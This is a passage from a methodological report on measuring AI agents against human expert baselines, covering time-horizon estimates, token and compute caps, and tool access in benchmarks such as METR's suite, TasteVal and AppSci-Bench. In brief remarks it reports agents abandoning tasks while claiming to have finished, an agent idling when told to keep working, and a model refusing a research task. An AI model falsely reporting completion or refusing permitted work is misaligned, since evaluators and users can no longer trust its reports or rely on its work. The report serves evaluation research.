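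The January suite contains five RE-Bench tasks, all of which count as eight hours long because that was the time limit. METR's announcement does not name the five long tasks with human baselines, but the matching number suggests they are the RE-Bench tasks. If so, the suite has no task of eight hours or more whose length comes from timing people to completion.

For the remaining long tasks, someone estimated how long a person would need. One example that Rein gave Filan is an attack on a modified version of MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without reasoning step by step, describes the HCAST estimates as forecasts by the tasks' creators. Among tasks with both an estimate and measured times, METR calculated that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. An eight-hour estimate could easily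 stand for a three-hour task or a 24-hour one.

Estimates of short jobs can be much worse. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners attempt four software repairs from another test suite, SWE-bench Verified. Its annotators had expected each repair to take less than 15 minutes, but the attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code, and the baseliners were new to it.

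Random errors also probably make the longest listed times too long on average, because a six-hour task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if someone has overestimated it. According to METR, this probably makes the best agents' time horizons too high. When METR treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%. Another method, which adds further noise to the data and extrapolates backwards, suggested a reduction of about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

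The choice of curve also matters. METR recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve fall gradually, which kept it above 50% for longer. Without them, the curve could stay near 100% on short tasks and then drop steeply. Removing the public tasks had an even larger effect, cutting the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded the handful of RE-Bench tasks, which have a fixed time limit.

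No task in the January suite is longer than 30 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had already said in a February progress report that it needed to build much longer tasks. The November update has such tasks, but longer tasks also need longer human baselines.

Trends over time are more reliable than the figure for any one agent, because an error that affects all agents equally does not change how fast their time horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move individual horizons by a factor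 of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be distorted if stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, because METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular.

A well-measured trend may also fail to carry over to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's trend does not carry over, because OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of agents show much slower growth between June and October 2026 than expected from METR's chart. His figures are for messier work and an 80% success rate, so they don't show that METR miscalculated, but they are a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work.

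### Choosing which hours to count

The choice between wall-clock and working time can decide whether a person or an agent wins. Suppose a person works from nine until three on Monday, starts a 12-hour training run, and works from nine until one on Tuesday. An agent reaches the same score in 16 hours without a break, including a 12-hour training run. The figures are invented, but the situation is common in machine-learning research.

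| What the evaluator counts | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 28 hours | 16 hours |
| Active work plus unattended computing, as in PaperBench | 22 hours | 16 hours |
| Active work only | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Active work for the person, elapsed time for the agent | 10 hours | 16 hours |

The agent is faster in the first three rows and slower in the last, where the training run counts against the agent but not the person. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by recording elapsed time, active time and unattended computing time for both. They can then use elapsed time to support claims about deadlines, and the person's active time to show how much labour an agent could replace.

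Evaluators should also decide before the test whether people may leave experiments running overnight. If those hours don't count toward the time limit, a participant can start a long run every evening and get far more computing done than an agent whose clock runs continuously. If they count in full, as in PaperBench, people may avoid long experiments they would normally run at work. An eight-hour limit on elapsed time rules out a 12-hour training run for both people and agents, which is fair but makes the task less like real research.

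### Telling both sides the limit and handling early stops

People and agents should both know the time limit, and agents should be able to check the time remaining, as people can. Agents may still plan poorly even with this information. Starace and colleagues gave agents up to 12 hours in their main PaperBench experiment and found that none planned well for the time available. Participants should also be told if only the best of three attempts will continue after a week, as in PaperBench, because knowing this gives them a reason to produce something presentable early.

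Many agents stop long before the deadline. In a sample of 32 failed runs by o1, Kwa and colleagues found 16 in which the agent had abandoned the task early or submitted an answer without checking it. In PaperBench, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either to have finished or to have met a problem it could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and changed the prompts, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. They suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, so the effect of the extra time alone is unclear.

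An evaluator who wants to know how an agent would perform in normal use should let it stop early and treat its last score as its score at the deadline. The evaluator should report both the hours the agent used and the hours it was allowed. An agent that scored 40 after two of its eight hours may have been unable to do better, or it may have stopped trying. A second set of runs without the option to stop can help show which, although an agent may spend the extra hours idle, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when asked to keep working for a set period.

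People also stop early, and the same rule should apply to them. Kwa and colleagues saw in recordings that some baseliners gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. If the human average includes only people who worked for at least seven hours, but the agent's average includes runs that ended after one, the evaluator is comparing only the persistent people to all of the agent's runs. Leaving out short human attempts can raise the human average if those people gave up, or lower it if they finished quickly.

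### Going beyond the hours people worked

Long human attempts are expensive, so it is tempting to measure people for eight hours and project their scores to 32. Suppose that people score 20 after two hours, 30 after four and 40 after eight. One reasonable reading is that each doubling of time adds 10 points:

score = 10 + 10·log₂(hours)

Another is that people are approaching a ceiling of 40:

score = 40·(1 − 2^(−hours ÷ 2))

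The second formula gives 20, 30 and 37.5 at the three measured times. With only a few participants, an evaluator could not reliably distinguish 37.5 from 40. At 32 hours, though, the first formula predicts 60 and the second predicts 40. An agent that scores 50 at 32 hours would lose to people under the first formula and beat them under the second, and the evaluator would have no human data to show which formula is right.

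A published human score can be labeled with more time than any one person spent on the task. RE-Bench limited its human baseliners to eight hours, so the 32-hour human result that Stanford HAI reports must combine shorter attempts or extrapolate from them. Four people who each start from scratch and work for eight hours may try more ideas than one person working for 32, but they can't build on what the others have learned. Evaluators who want to make a claim about 32 hours should have at least a few people work for that long. Otherwise, they should end the comparison at eight hours.

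## Setting token and computing limits

An agent with an eight-hour time limit can run out of tokens in the first hour or spend most of its time waiting for a graphics processor. Evaluators therefore usually also set a token budget and a limit on experiment compute. They can match experiment compute by giving a human expert the same processor for the same number of hours, but they cannot match the token budget because human thought is not measured in tokens.

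A token cap constrains only the agent. People in a human baseline can think until their time runs out, so a test of whether the agent matches them should give it enough tokens that the cap does not determine the result.

### Raising the cap until success stops rising

To find such a cap, evaluators run the agent on a sample of tasks, then repeat with higher caps until the success rate stops rising. According to METR, Kwa and colleagues gave their models enough tokens for success rates to level off.

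METR usually limited agents to 2 million tokens on HCAST tasks. It considered this enough not to hold agents back, because those of the time stopped improving early. The limit came into question in 2025, when METR evaluated o3. On HCAST, o3 apparently had 16 million tokens per task, eight times as many as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and Claude's at 54 minutes, and the larger budget might explain part of the gap. A METR staff member mostly doubted that more tokens would have helped, but conceded that the 2-million limit might be out of date and said a colleague was re-evaluating it.

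A plateau found with one model may not hold for the next. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI governance, describes the largest useful token budget as growing over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same on hacking tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI worked with Irregular, an AI security company, to test older and newer models with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Both older and newer models gained from the extra tokens, but those released from November 2025 onwards gained more and could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

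Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. On a curve like that, evaluators won't find a plateau, so they have to stop raising the budget for some other reason, usually money. Single runs are cheap, but repeating many tasks many times is expensive. At the 50-million cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Jaffe and Sherburn value an expert's time at $119 an hour, so $10 would pay for about five minutes.

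Irregular suggests choosing the cap by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, much of the money goes to runs that continue long after a fatal mistake. The cap with the lowest cost per success lies in between. It suits a buyer who wants to know what the agent costs to use, but a safety evaluator would still need to test higher caps, because the agent may solve the hardest tasks only with a larger budget.

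### How far scores rise beyond the usual budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the test beyond hacking. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold, and added AISI's existing results on two sets of hacking tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other five only that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. The scaffold summarized the older part of a run's record when the whole record grew too long for the model to read at once, and ended the run if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

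The caps covered all of the model's input, output and reasoning. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the level usual in published tests to the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Cap in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (jobs at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
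| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain amounts to about one and a half problems in a sample of only 12, and it varied greatly between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because published tests already use large budgets. A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. A 2-million-token cap would probably have prevented part of that improvement.

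To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its growth at the cap:

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They counted a curve as level if it grew by less than 1 percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. Each TerminalBench curve comes from 430 runs, five on each of 86 tasks. One run that first succeeds in the second half of its budget adds 0.23 points, and two add 0.47, so a single run can determine whether a curve counts as level.

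By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving. A cap that suited the older models would have hidden part of the newer models' lead.

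Greater efficiency may not solve this problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks analyzed, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator who keeps last year's cap is therefore likely to underestimate this year's models, especially on hard tasks.

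### Long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Tasks that took people twice as long needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0), although individual tasks varied widely. An hour of human work typically corresponds to millions of tokens. In *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

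A single cap for all tasks may leave short tasks unaffected but cut off the long ones, which largely determine a strong agent's time horizon. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the past year's trend in time horizons about 60% steeper. For example, if horizons doubled every four months at the lower cap, they would double every two and a half months at the higher one.

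AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens is too low but keeps it deliberately. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that without the cap, agents succeed too often for time horizons to be calculated. The calculation requires tasks that the agent fails, and the suite had few of them left. With the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and without it, GPT-5.5 always solved all six. Anthropic's Mythos Preview always solved all six even with the cap.

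The cap therefore makes the test hard enough to separate the models. METR also gives this as a reason for setting a fixed budget for agents. A fixed budget keeps results comparable across models, but nothing makes 2.5 million tokens equivalent to an expert's working day, so a horizon measured this way is a poor basis for a claim about people. AISI includes the cap when it reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

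The exact 14-hour figure is also uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task it tested and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The increase from 2 hours is still too large to dismiss.

Evaluators who cannot afford a high cap on every task could set each cap in proportion to the time humans need for the task. They could also give the agent one budget for the whole suite and let it decide how to divide that budget among tasks, as an employee would. METR points out that a shared budget is a different test from a fixed budget per task, so scores from the two should not appear on the same chart.

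### How TasteVal matches experiment compute

TasteVal comes closest to giving people and agents equal experiment compute. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for its eight tasks, all of whom had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The tasks are secret so that models can't train on them, but the paper includes the instructions for a similar, unused task. In that task, a person or model gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and selects 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average prediction error on cleaner text in all nine languages.

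Each experiment goes through the same steps:

1. The researcher describes the experiment in words, for example an equal share of text for every language with no filtering.
2. A monitoring model rejects the description if it is too vague to carry out or prescribes details of the code.
3. The coding agent, which always runs on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It does not know whether a person or a model sent the request.
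4. The researcher reads the report, including a score on a validation set, and decides what to try next. A separate test set, whose scores stay hidden from the researcher, determines the final result.

A fast programmer therefore has little advantage over a slow one. The set-up also does not seem to have limited the models' performance, since Opus 4.8 got almost the same result when it did both jobs itself.

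Time counts towards the 40 H100 hours whenever the processor's monitoring software shows any activity, including during scoring. A badly written training run that keeps the processor 5% busy therefore uses up the budget as fast as one that keeps it fully busy, but everyone has the same coding agent, so this should affect humans and models about equally. The model has no token limit, and its scaffold doesn't let it finish before one of the budgets runs out, so the model cannot lose by stopping early.

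The other budget, 120 hours of wall-clock time, had little effect, because no expert and only 1.3% of model runs reached it. The median model run lasted 48 hours, and the median expert worked for 67. If the clock ran continuously, 120 hours was five days, and the median expert worked more than 13 hours a day. This suggests that the experts' clock may not have run overnight.

### What the compute multiplier measures

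Jaffe and Sherburn define the compute multiplier as the processor hours the expert needs to reach a score divided by the hours the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the expert's is lower, the comparison counts the model's hours only until it first passed that score, and counts all 40 of the expert's hours.

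This rule can make a narrow win look large. An expert might reach her best result after 22 hours and find nothing better in the remaining 18. A model that reaches a marginally higher score after 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2, even though the expert reached her best only two hours later. If the expert had instead reached the marginally higher score after 20 hours, the multiplier would have been 0.5. The rule also ignores how far a model finishes above the expert's final score and counts only how early the model passed it.

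Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers with a geometric mean, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. They compare each model with the closest of three references by release date: GPT-4, the experts (whom they date to the release of Opus 4.8) and Opus 5.0. They therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0, then convert the resulting multipliers into expert units using models that can be measured against both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

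| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0, maximum effort | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.0, medium effort | 0.97 (0.58–1.81) | 1.07 |
| Opus 5.0, low effort | 0.58 (0.39–0.93) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

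Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard scaffold whose whole interval lies above 1. The interval is wide, including both a 15% saving in processor hours per unit of progress and a fourfold saving, mainly because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. With only eight tasks, one or two can change the average a lot. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but scoring every model on the other seven gives almost the same figure, 2.25.

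The two measures in the table have recently grown at very different rates. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7–5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The rates can differ this much because late in an attempt an expert may spend many hours on a small improvement, and a model that gets there slightly faster saves all of those hours. The slower rate is the better measure of how much the models' results have improved.

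Experts and models also got a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation set on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. No experts attempted this version, so 0.54 is a lower bound on the model's multiplier against experts working under the same conditions.

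### How reasoning effort changes the result

The three rows for Opus 5.0 use the same model and processor budget but differ in the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At low effort, Opus 5.0 was clearly less efficient than the experts. At maximum effort, its estimate was above theirs, although the interval includes 1. An evaluator who tested only the low setting would have reported that the experts were more efficient.

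Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model think even more. In a modified scaffold, Opus 5.0 could not sit idle between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, listed conditions for cancelling an experiment and searched the literature more widely. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at ordinary maximum effort and cost 53% more. The interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

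Tokens can partly replace experiment compute, because a researcher who correctly predicts that an experiment will fail does not have to run it. People make the same trade when they spend an afternoon thinking instead of starting another training run, but their thinking is far more expensive than a model's. If a comparison matches processor hours but does not limit thinking, both sides should work at the highest effort that helps them, and the evaluator should report the model's effort setting.

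### What TasteVal leaves unmatched

Each side had 40 hours on an H100 at $2.50 an hour, which accounts for about $100 of the cost of a run. That is about a third of Opus 5.5's $282 total and 1% of the expert's $9,123. TasteVal therefore matches people and models on a resource that was one of the cheapest parts of the work for people. If an expert had only $282 and spent $100 of it on the H100, the rest would pay for about an hour and a half of labour.

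Jaffe and Sherburn expect that models could do significantly better with as much money as the experts. The cost of a model run also depends on engineering unrelated to research skill. In early trials, a small change that let the scaffold reuse stored text more often cut the cost of the researcher model about fivefold without affecting its score. The same budget would have bought the model much less thinking before that change than after it.

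The result also applies only to serial compute, meaning one experiment at a time on one processor. A multiplier of 2 means that the model reaches the same score in half the time on that processor, not that it would need only half the processors in a large cluster. If every experiment takes two hours, 40 hours on one processor allow 20 experiments, and each can build on all the earlier ones. Ten hours on four processors also allow 20 experiments, but they run in five rounds of four, and experiments in the same round cannot build on each other.

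The experts who set the baseline proposed an average of 49 experiments per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5. Part of the difference is style. Experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1, the model Jaffe and Sherburn describe, tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. Someone used to many small steps might be hurt more by a cluster that allows few rounds of experiments, or might plan differently. Jaffe and Sherburn think models' efficiency is probably growing faster with parallel compute than with serial compute, but TasteVal does not test this.

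The same choice arises with tokens. An evaluator can use 10 million tokens on one long run or on ten separate runs of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at each benchmark's token cap, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted an above-median answer as a success. It added only 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 on TerminalBench. Short runs helped on these tasks only once each run had enough tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting did better than one long run only when the total budget exceeded about 23 million tokens.

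Newer models gained less from splitting a token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who sets a token budget therefore also needs to specify how many runs share it.

### Finding a binding cap in the logs

A cap binds if it changes the result, so the reason each run ended is worth checking first. McFadyen and colleagues ran models on five benchmarks. Without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs ended because they ran out of tokens, compared with at most 8% on the other four benchmarks. With feedback, 13% of all TerminalBench runs ran out of tokens, but 39% of failed runs did. The share of failed runs is more informative because feedback lets a model stop once it has succeeded, before it reaches the cap.

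A cap may lower scores even when few runs reach it. On FrontierMath, no more than 6% of runs used all their tokens, yet several newer models were still improving at the cap. The log should also record how many tokens each successful run had used when it first succeeded. If many runs succeed just before the cap, a higher cap would probably have produced more successes.

A flat curve can also be misleading when something other than the token cap ended the runs. On HealthBench without feedback, the rule against repeated answers stopped every run before it reached the 10-million-token cap. The models had run out of new answers, so the result does not show what they could have done with 10 million tokens of useful work. Limits on steps, time or tokens per model call can also create a false plateau. McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens. The log should record each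 of these limits separately. It should also record time lost to outages at the model provider, which otherwise looks like idleness. In TasteVal, such failures blocked a model or the coding agent for more than 100 minutes in 0.8% of runs.

In TasteVal, nearly every attempt is meant to use all 40 hours of experiment compute, so the useful check is instead whether scores were still improving near the end. After hour 30, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's, so the limit held the newer model back more often. Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended earlier, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any limit from 10 to 40 hours. They saw no clear sign that experts would overtake the models with more than 40 hours, but only a longer test could settle that.

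The most direct way to check a token cap is to raise it and rerun the attempts it cut off, as AISI did for the one long task that GPT-5.5 did not always solve. If that costs too much, the evaluator can at least give a range. An agent that succeeded in 60% of runs, failed in 15% and ran out of tokens in 25% might have scored from 60% to 85% with a larger budget. If people scored 70% on the same tasks, the evaluator cannot tell from these results whether the agent or the people are better at them.

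## Giving both sides tools, knowledge and help

An agent and an expert with the same hours and processor don't have equal chances if only one of them can look things up or check a score while working. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents, which is a good starting point, but people and agents need different things to do the same work.

### Matching access step by step

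HCAST instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. Both sides should get the same text and the same right to ask questions about it. If a person can email the organiser about an unclear sentence while the agent has to guess, the person gets help that the written rules don't mention.

Cutting off the internet would probably slow people more than agents. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. A model has usually learned such things in training. With internet access, however, either side may find a published solution, so evaluators should log the pages both visit.

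Giving agents and people identical access to software can be unfair to both. An agent can do all of METR's longer tasks through typed commands, but a person at a bare command line loses the editor they use every day. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so its scaffold has to shorten the record of a long attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn capped that record at 200,000 tokens; in their early tests, models able to read far more did no better without the cap. An editor for the person and a way to shorten the record for the agent are different tools, but each removes an obstacle unrelated to the task.

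Evaluators should not correct for a tool that an agent has but fails to use, because deciding when to use a tool is part of the job. In one of METR's tasks, the agents knew that a file in their working environment described the interface they needed, but they typically guessed at commands and opened the file only after an error. These models were from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave better.

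Access to the scoring function may have a large effect. In the TasteVal runs without it, Opus 5.0 and the older Opus 4.5 each lost roughly half of their compute multiplier, although neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. It is unknown whether experts would have lost as much.

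Automatic scoring may favour agents. A main author of METR's time-horizon study points out that developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, which makes it hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overstate how well the models do real work. Quick, reliable scores are rare in ordinary research, so an evaluator making claims about it should withhold the score from both sides.

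People and agents also use feedback differently during an attempt. In TasteVal, experts and models could ask a separate model what the coding agent was doing. All 24 experts did so, a median of 28 times each. Models asked questions in only 69% of their runs, with a median of four questions in those runs. Removing this option would apply the same rule to both sides but would probably hurt the experts more.

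Agents often get practice that people don't. Before a full evaluation, METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures caused by the set-up. A baseliner with no practice has to learn the submission procedure while the timer runs. An untimed practice task would give baseliners a fair equivalent. If the same people attempt several tasks under different conditions, they improve with practice. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) therefore recommends assigning conditions at random or balancing their order.

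### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

Matching the two sides' knowledge of a particular project is much harder than matching their software. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories, all real work for its staff. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so they split it, making six tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each task 5 to 12 times.

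Maintainers graded the submissions as they would a colleague's work. A submission got 1 if they could use it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. METR also tried contractors as graders, but the contractors agreed with each other much less than the maintainers did.

The finding that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from only four comparisons, because the contractors attempted four of the six tasks.

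| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step that draws a plot | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Add reweighting to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0.85 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

On the second task, the contractor spent 113 minutes without producing usable work, so the real gap was larger than the difference in times. On the third, the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task.

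The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At the time, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. With β set to 1, METR's formula predicts an average success rate of 83% on these four tasks if the maintainers' times are used as the task lengths, and 31% if the contractors' times are used. o1's average score was 0.43, which is closer to the contractor prediction, although a score with partial marks is not quite a success rate. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the results are not inconsistent with contractor times, and four tasks could not support a much stronger claim.

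Contractors and models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools or methods in the code, and one question was what bootstrapping meant. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. A maintainer wrote the comments in less than five minutes, but no model completed that task in about 30 runs.

An evaluator who claims "human level" therefore has to specify which humans the agent is being compared with. An agent that can repair the plotting step seems much more capable if the task is measured by the contractor's time rather than the maintainer's. If the ratios between contractors' and maintainers' times held generally, a two-hour time horizon would correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. The ratio is probably smaller on METR's main suite, because its tasks are designed to need little background.

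To claim that an agent can replace experienced staff, an evaluator needs a baseline from people who know the project. For a claim about newcomers, both sides can start from the same documents. In *SciΠvot* (2026), 13 doctoral students and postdocs read the records of research projects they had never seen and chose between two plans, with the senior researcher's correction as the right answer. They chose correctly in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%, against 50% for guessing). The models had the same records, so the test compares how well newcomers and models infer an insider's judgment from them.

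### How much AI help people may use

Evaluators can bar baseliners from using AI, allow it for some parts of the work or allow it freely. A ban lets evaluators compare an agent with people working without AI. HCAST used such a ban, and METR discarded attempts in which people had used prohibited AI tools.

When people get only restricted help, the comparison supports a narrower claim, about the part of the work they still do themselves. TasteVal gives everyone the same coding agent but leaves the design of experiments to the experts. It can be hard to keep the help from influencing the part left to people. In *SciΠvot*, the person made the final choice, but an AI assistant could explain the project record and the differences between the two plans. Such an explanation can easily hint at the better plan, so the 73.4% may include some of the assistant's judgment.

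If human participants can use AI freely, the comparison is between an agent working alone and a professional with current tools. PaperBench and RE-Bench both allowed this. Kwa and colleagues warn that AI use may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench, and therefore the score an agent needs to pass. METR's time horizons combine results from people who worked without AI on HCAST and people who could use it on RE-Bench.

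A free-use baseline also goes out of date as assistants improve. A person with a 2024 assistant sets a different baseline from the same person with a 2026 one, so the result should include the assistant's name and version. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, already calls for developers to describe the resources that human participants had.

People who use AI can do worse than the AI alone, so they are not always harder to beat. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 8,723 judgments by clinicians in six settings. The clinicians did better with AI support than without it in every setting, but worse than the model alone. In such a case, an agent could beat the assisted professionals even if it were just the same model working alone.

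One baseline is therefore often not enough. *Between Spark and Silicon* recommends measuring a human-led workflow, the same workflow with AI assistance, and an agent with the same tools. It also recommends using the same underlying model for different agents where possible, and warns against making the human-led version artificially weak, for example by removing the scripts and automatic checks that a good engineering team uses.

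### AppSci-Bench

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) let people use AI freely in *AppSci-Bench*. The benchmark has seven tasks in which a person or model builds an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices. Another model plays the business customer and reveals detailed requirements only when asked. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on cases its builder has not seen.

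Two people attempted each task, and neither had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8. They were compared with Opus 4.8 running in the researchers' own scaffold, with a limit of three hours per build. The agent's scores are averages over three successful builds, so failed builds don't count.

| What the finished agent must do | Human attempts | Opus 4.8 alone |
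|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarise customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Handle airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about customer data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Help bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

People averaged 0.58 over the seven tasks, and Opus 4.8 alone averaged 0.54. The better human attempt beat the model on every task except slides. Two attempts at the same task often differed by 0.2 or more, so the 0.04 gap is too small to show who is better.

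Srivastava and colleagues present this as an answer to the shortage of non-AI baselines, but nobody in the study had to work without AI. The participants could use the same model as the agent, so the results show roughly what a person adds to Opus 4.8 in about four hours, not how the agent compares with an unaided person.

People probably contributed partly by asking better questions. They obtained 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. They also kept going back to the customer while they built, with a median of more than 20 exchanges, whereas the agent tended to ask its questions first and then build.

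Other studies suggest a similar division of labour. In the data-science competition described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), participants reported that AI sped up coding but that people made the decisions that determined performance. Several teams said their scores fell when they accepted the AI's proposals uncritically. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a test of office work, 20 experts who could use agents scored higher than agents alone at every level of difficulty. Neither finding shows how well the people would have done without AI.

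Humans and agents had unequal tools in AppSci-Bench. The researchers' scaffold passed the coding to a second agent, which saw only the first agent's written instructions. In 4 of 18 Opus 4.8 builds that had to read attached files, those instructions left out the name of the field containing the file. This never happened when Srivastava and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code for another part of their study. On the policy-violation task, one build with the omission scored 0.37, while another whose instructions mentioned the file data scored 0.50, more than the weaker human attempt. Some of the human lead on that task may therefore come from the scaffold, and comparing humans with the Claude Code runs would have been fairer.

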